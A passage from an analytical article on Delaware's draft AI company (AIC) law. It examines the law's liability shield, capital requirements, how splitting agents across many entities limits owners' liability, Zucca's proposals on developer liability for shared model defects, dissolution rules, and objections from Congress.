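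A more troubling clause requires the AIC to reimburse its owner for the legal costs of being sued as owner, unless the claim arises from the owner's breach of its duties or of the limits on payments. If a victim sues both the AIC and its owner, the owner's legal fees could use up a small AIC's money before the victim collects any. In an insolvency, the draft gives priority only to the state's annual tax of $1,000.

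The 36-page draft does not require insurance. An AIC "may" buy it, but the clause that allows this is mainly about protecting the owner. The committee can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require coverage for accident victims. The D&O Diary, a blog about the insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers, calls the AIC arguably an entirely new challenge for that industry. Without an insurance requirement, no private firm with its own money at stake would examine the agent the way insurers examined drillers in Texas.

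### A thousand companies, one owner

The draft limits each AIC to one owner and forbids AICs from owning other AICs. It does not limit how many AICs one owner may have, and it never combines their assets. During the trial, the owner would need a separate approval for each innovation, so it could not quickly create hundreds of AICs. But Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that the state wants to "exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the test goes well. If legislators then dropped the committee's approval, each extra AIC would cost its owner little more than the minimum capital and the annual tax.

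Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an owner runs a thousand copies of an agent, each in its own AIC. The table compares this with a single company that holds the same total, $100 million. In both cases, nobody has insurance and the owner adds no money after an accident.

| What happens | Harm | A thousand AICs pay | One company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent fails | $5 million | $0.1 million | $5 million |
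| 200 agents fail together because of a defect in their shared model | $1 billion | $20 million | $100 million |

The split also gives the owner less reason to take care. Suppose human checks cost $10,000 a year per agent and would prevent a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million accident. On average, the checks would save the single company $50,000 a year per agent but a separate AIC only $1,000, so only the single company would buy them.

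New York's taxi owners split their fleets in the same way. Delaware would also collect more tax from the split, because a thousand AICs would pay $1 million a year, compared with $1,000 for a single one.

### Zucca's model of splitting and shared defects

Even the single company in the example pays for only a tenth of the harm when 200 agents fail together. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats legal personality for AI as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, and works out when it is compatible with efficient care, which means taking precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

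He argues that splitting makes a capital requirement for each entity ineffective, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. He adds that entities with a few units each would still keep most of the liability shield. If the law forced the owner in the example to put ten agents in each company, every company would hold $1 million, only a fifth of the cost of one accident.

The other difficulty is that many entities run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail at once. Insurance and pooled funds work because accidents usually happen at different times, and a shared defect removes that advantage. The model's developer is best placed to fix the defect, but bears only a small part of the harm under current liability rules.

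Suppose a shared defect has a 0.4% chance each year of causing the $1 billion disaster, and the developer could remove it for $1.5 million a year. The expected harm is $4 million a year, so the repair is worth making. But the expected loss is only $80,000 a year for the thousand AICs together and $400,000 for the single company, so neither would pay the developer enough to fix the defect.

Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans to investors and so has less reason to check that the borrowers can repay. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk, but Zucca concludes that an AI developer should bear nearly all of the loss that its customers cannot pay. In the example, the split AICs leave $980 million unpaid. A developer that had to cover 5% of this would expect to pay about $196,000 a year, too little to justify the repair. Covering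 all of it would raise the expected payment to $3.9 million a year, and the developer would make the repair. Zucca thinks a developer should bear the full harm that its defects cause when nobody can observe its safety work.

His last point is that removing the defect in the example would not reduce the capital that regulators require the firm to hold. Insurance rules commonly require a firm to hold enough to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. The defect causes a disaster once in 250 years, which falls outside that limit, so the firm holds no capital for it.

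The Delaware draft includes none of Zucca's proposals. He would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. He would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

The result is theoretical, and no AICs exist yet to test it on. His remedies do fit different cases, though. Adding up liability works when one owner has a thousand AICs, much as South Africa's rule works against split fleets. It doesn't help when a thousand unrelated owners rent the same model. In that case, only holding the developer liable would cover the loss. Few developers could set aside close to $1 billion for one defect, so Delaware would have to consider that this remedy would favour the largest companies and might stop smaller ones from publishing models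 that anyone can download.

### Who the public record would name

The certificate that creates an AIC must name its owner, which the founding papers of an ordinary Delaware LLC need not do. But that owner may be an LLC, and the draft does not require anyone to record the human behind it. During the trial, the owner would always be an entity, because individuals cannot apply.

The owner must give the AIC's registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers, a human representative's name and contact details. The agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, which excludes an operator's own mailbox company. But the representative can be anyone the owner designates, so a hired nominee would qualify. An AIC cannot own an AIC, but the draft would not clearly stop an LLC run by software, of the kind Bayern described, from owning one.

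The committee could ask applicants who controls them, but § 8011 keeps whatever they submit out of public records. The state may share it with other agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and auditors, but the draft does not provide for sharing it with an injured person. A victim who sues can still demand documents from the owner, but only after finding out enough to start a case. The owner is also barred from telling the general public about complaints that the state has shared with other agencies, unless a law requires it, so one victim may never hear of another.

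### Closing the company

The owner may dissolve an AIC at any time but must pay the AIC's debts before taking what is left. The AIC can write to known claimants and give them at least 120 days to reply, and those who miss the deadline lose their claims. If the AIC rejects a claim, the claimant has 90 days to sue.

For everyone else, the AIC can publish a single notice in a newspaper that circulates in Delaware. Anyone who does not sue within three years of the notice loses their claim. A person in Ohio whose bank details an agent leaked would have no particular reason to see the notice.

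Within the three years, a claimant can collect from whatever the AIC has left, and from the owner up to the amount it took out after the dissolution. Profits that the owner took before the dissolution are safer from claimants, so an owner could withdraw everything above the minimum each year and close the AIC with little more than $100,000 in it.

The draft offers a better but optional procedure, in which an AIC asks the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to decide how much to set aside for claims likely to appear later. The court can appoint someone to represent the unknown claimants, at the AIC's expense. But the AIC need not set aside anything for claims that will probably appear after the three years. If the agent wrote faulty software and the fault was discovered in the fourth year, the people harmed could not claim against the AIC.

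Evidence may disappear even sooner. The manager must make a signed record of every action, which is one of the draft's most useful rules for proving what an agent did. But the owner has to keep its records for only two years after its test ends, so someone who sued in the third year might find that the owner had already deleted them without breaking the draft's rule.

### Delaware law for accidents elsewhere

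An owner would hardly need to move an AIC to a more lenient jurisdiction, because Delaware's protection would generally apply in other states too. Under § 81-104, Delaware law decides whether an owner must pay the AIC's debts, and courts in other states usually settle that question by the law of the state where the company was formed. If an agent caused an accident in Texas, a court might use Texas law to decide that the AIC owed $5 million and Delaware law to decide that its owner owed none of it. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would prevent this, because the law of the place where the accident happened would set the limit on the owner's liability.

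The draft does more to bring owners before a court. Owners and their representatives irrevocably accept the authority of Delaware's courts, so an owner could not stay away from the case and later object that it had never accepted that authority, as Cape did after the Texas asbestos judgment. But this consent does not bind an owner's foreign parent company.

Disputes connected with an AIC's transactions during the trial program must go to the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. Business customers learn this before they deal with the AIC. An owner might try to apply the rule to an injured stranger by arguing that the accident happened in connection with some transaction. The draft should state that the rule does not cover injured strangers.

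### Would the shield hold?

According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owners as intended. Jenkins wonders why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. The draft law's text gives Lipton's doubt some support.

The duty to keep the AIC funded could remove the owner's liability shield entirely. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 causes $5 million of harm. Its liabilities now exceed its assets, so it is no longer adequately capitalised. The owner must add about $5 million to correct that, and § 81-403 lets a creditor enforce the duty. On this reading, the owner pays for all the harm. But § 81-303 also protects the owner from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to choose between the two clauses.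 The owner could argue that the draft's whole purpose was to limit liability. The victim could argue that the funding duty is worth very little if it ends as soon as creditors need it.

Even a victim who won this argument might collect nothing, because the owner could be an LLC with no other property. If one LLC owned all thousand AICs, a court could order the sale of its interests in the others to pay the judgment. A careful group would therefore put a separate LLC above each AIC. The committee could notice this during the trial, since each applicant must prove that it is itself adequately funded.

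Another clause, § 8003, provides that an applicant in the sandbox is "not immune from civil damages", and the draft makes its company rules subject to its sandbox rules. A claimant could therefore argue that § 8003 overrides the shield. This argument is weaker than the one about funding, because the sandbox rules also require an AIC to tell its business partners about the shield.

The most likely way around the shield is to sue the owner for its own conduct. The draft protects an owner from liability "solely" for being an owner, and § 81-302 preserves claims based on what the owner itself did. MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is not a corporation* explains that courts have read the word "solely" in Delaware's LLC statute to mean that members are still liable for their own obligations. If the owner was careless in choosing the agent, testing it or giving it access to a bank account, a victim could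 sue for that negligence without piercing any veil. But the victim would have to prove fault, which is not always necessary when a business is liable for its agent's mistakes.

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that possible liability to third parties gives owners an incentive to monitor AI managers closely. A liability shield that was certain to work would weaken that incentive. While it remained unclear whether the shield worked, owners would still have some reason to supervise their agents, but injured people would have to pay for the lawsuits that settled the question.

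### The case for a clear target

Patibanda-Sanchez promoted the plan in Fortune with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They argue that prohibition would fail, and that without an accountable home in the United States the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court could reach. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, said that nobody is clearly accountable now when agents' transactions go wrong.

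Besides the signed records, the draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can work out, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. These presumptions would make it much easier for a claimant to prove what a machine intended. Registration would also help in the cases that worry Arbel and colleagues, where copies of an agent have acted and nobody can tell which copy belongs to whom.

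However, when a known business uses an agent, victims can already sue the business and reach everything it owns. Air Canada could not shift responsibility to its chatbot. An AIC would instead give victims a defendant with fewer assets. Delaware could require registration and records without offering a liability shield in return, but Zeberkiewicz argues that the chance to test an autonomous entity with such a shield is what would attract companies to the sandbox.

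The comparison therefore depends on what the owner would have done otherwise. The AIC gives victims more money and better evidence if the owner would have run the agent in an ordinary LLC with $5,000 in the bank, but it leaves them worse off if the owner would have run the agent in its own name. Applicants willing to appear before a committee that includes the Attorney General are probably established companies, and some would otherwise have used the agent in their own name. People who want anonymous infrastructure abroad are unlikely to apply, so the sandbox would do little about them.

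### Objections from Congress and elsewhere

In a letter to Governor Meyer on 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, warned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan, and said his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office was reviewing the letter later that week. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and poorly justified.

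Comer's main objection is sound for strangers the company injures, but weaker for business customers, who learn about the liability shield in advance and can refuse to do business with it. A federal law blocking Delaware's experiment would not stop people from putting agents in charge of ordinary LLCs, which have no minimum funding requirement. If Congress acted, a funding requirement would protect victims better than a ban on one kind of company.

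His question about industry involvement also has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme wrote the Fortune article with the founder whose firm is helping to build it. Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to the state.

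The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital, chair the committee, appoint two of its members and decide whether to suspend an AIC, while the state would earn more from every additional company. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that the minimum would be too low. Legislators could reduce the conflict by writing the method for calculating the minimum into the Act, and by basing the minimum on all the agents one owner controls.
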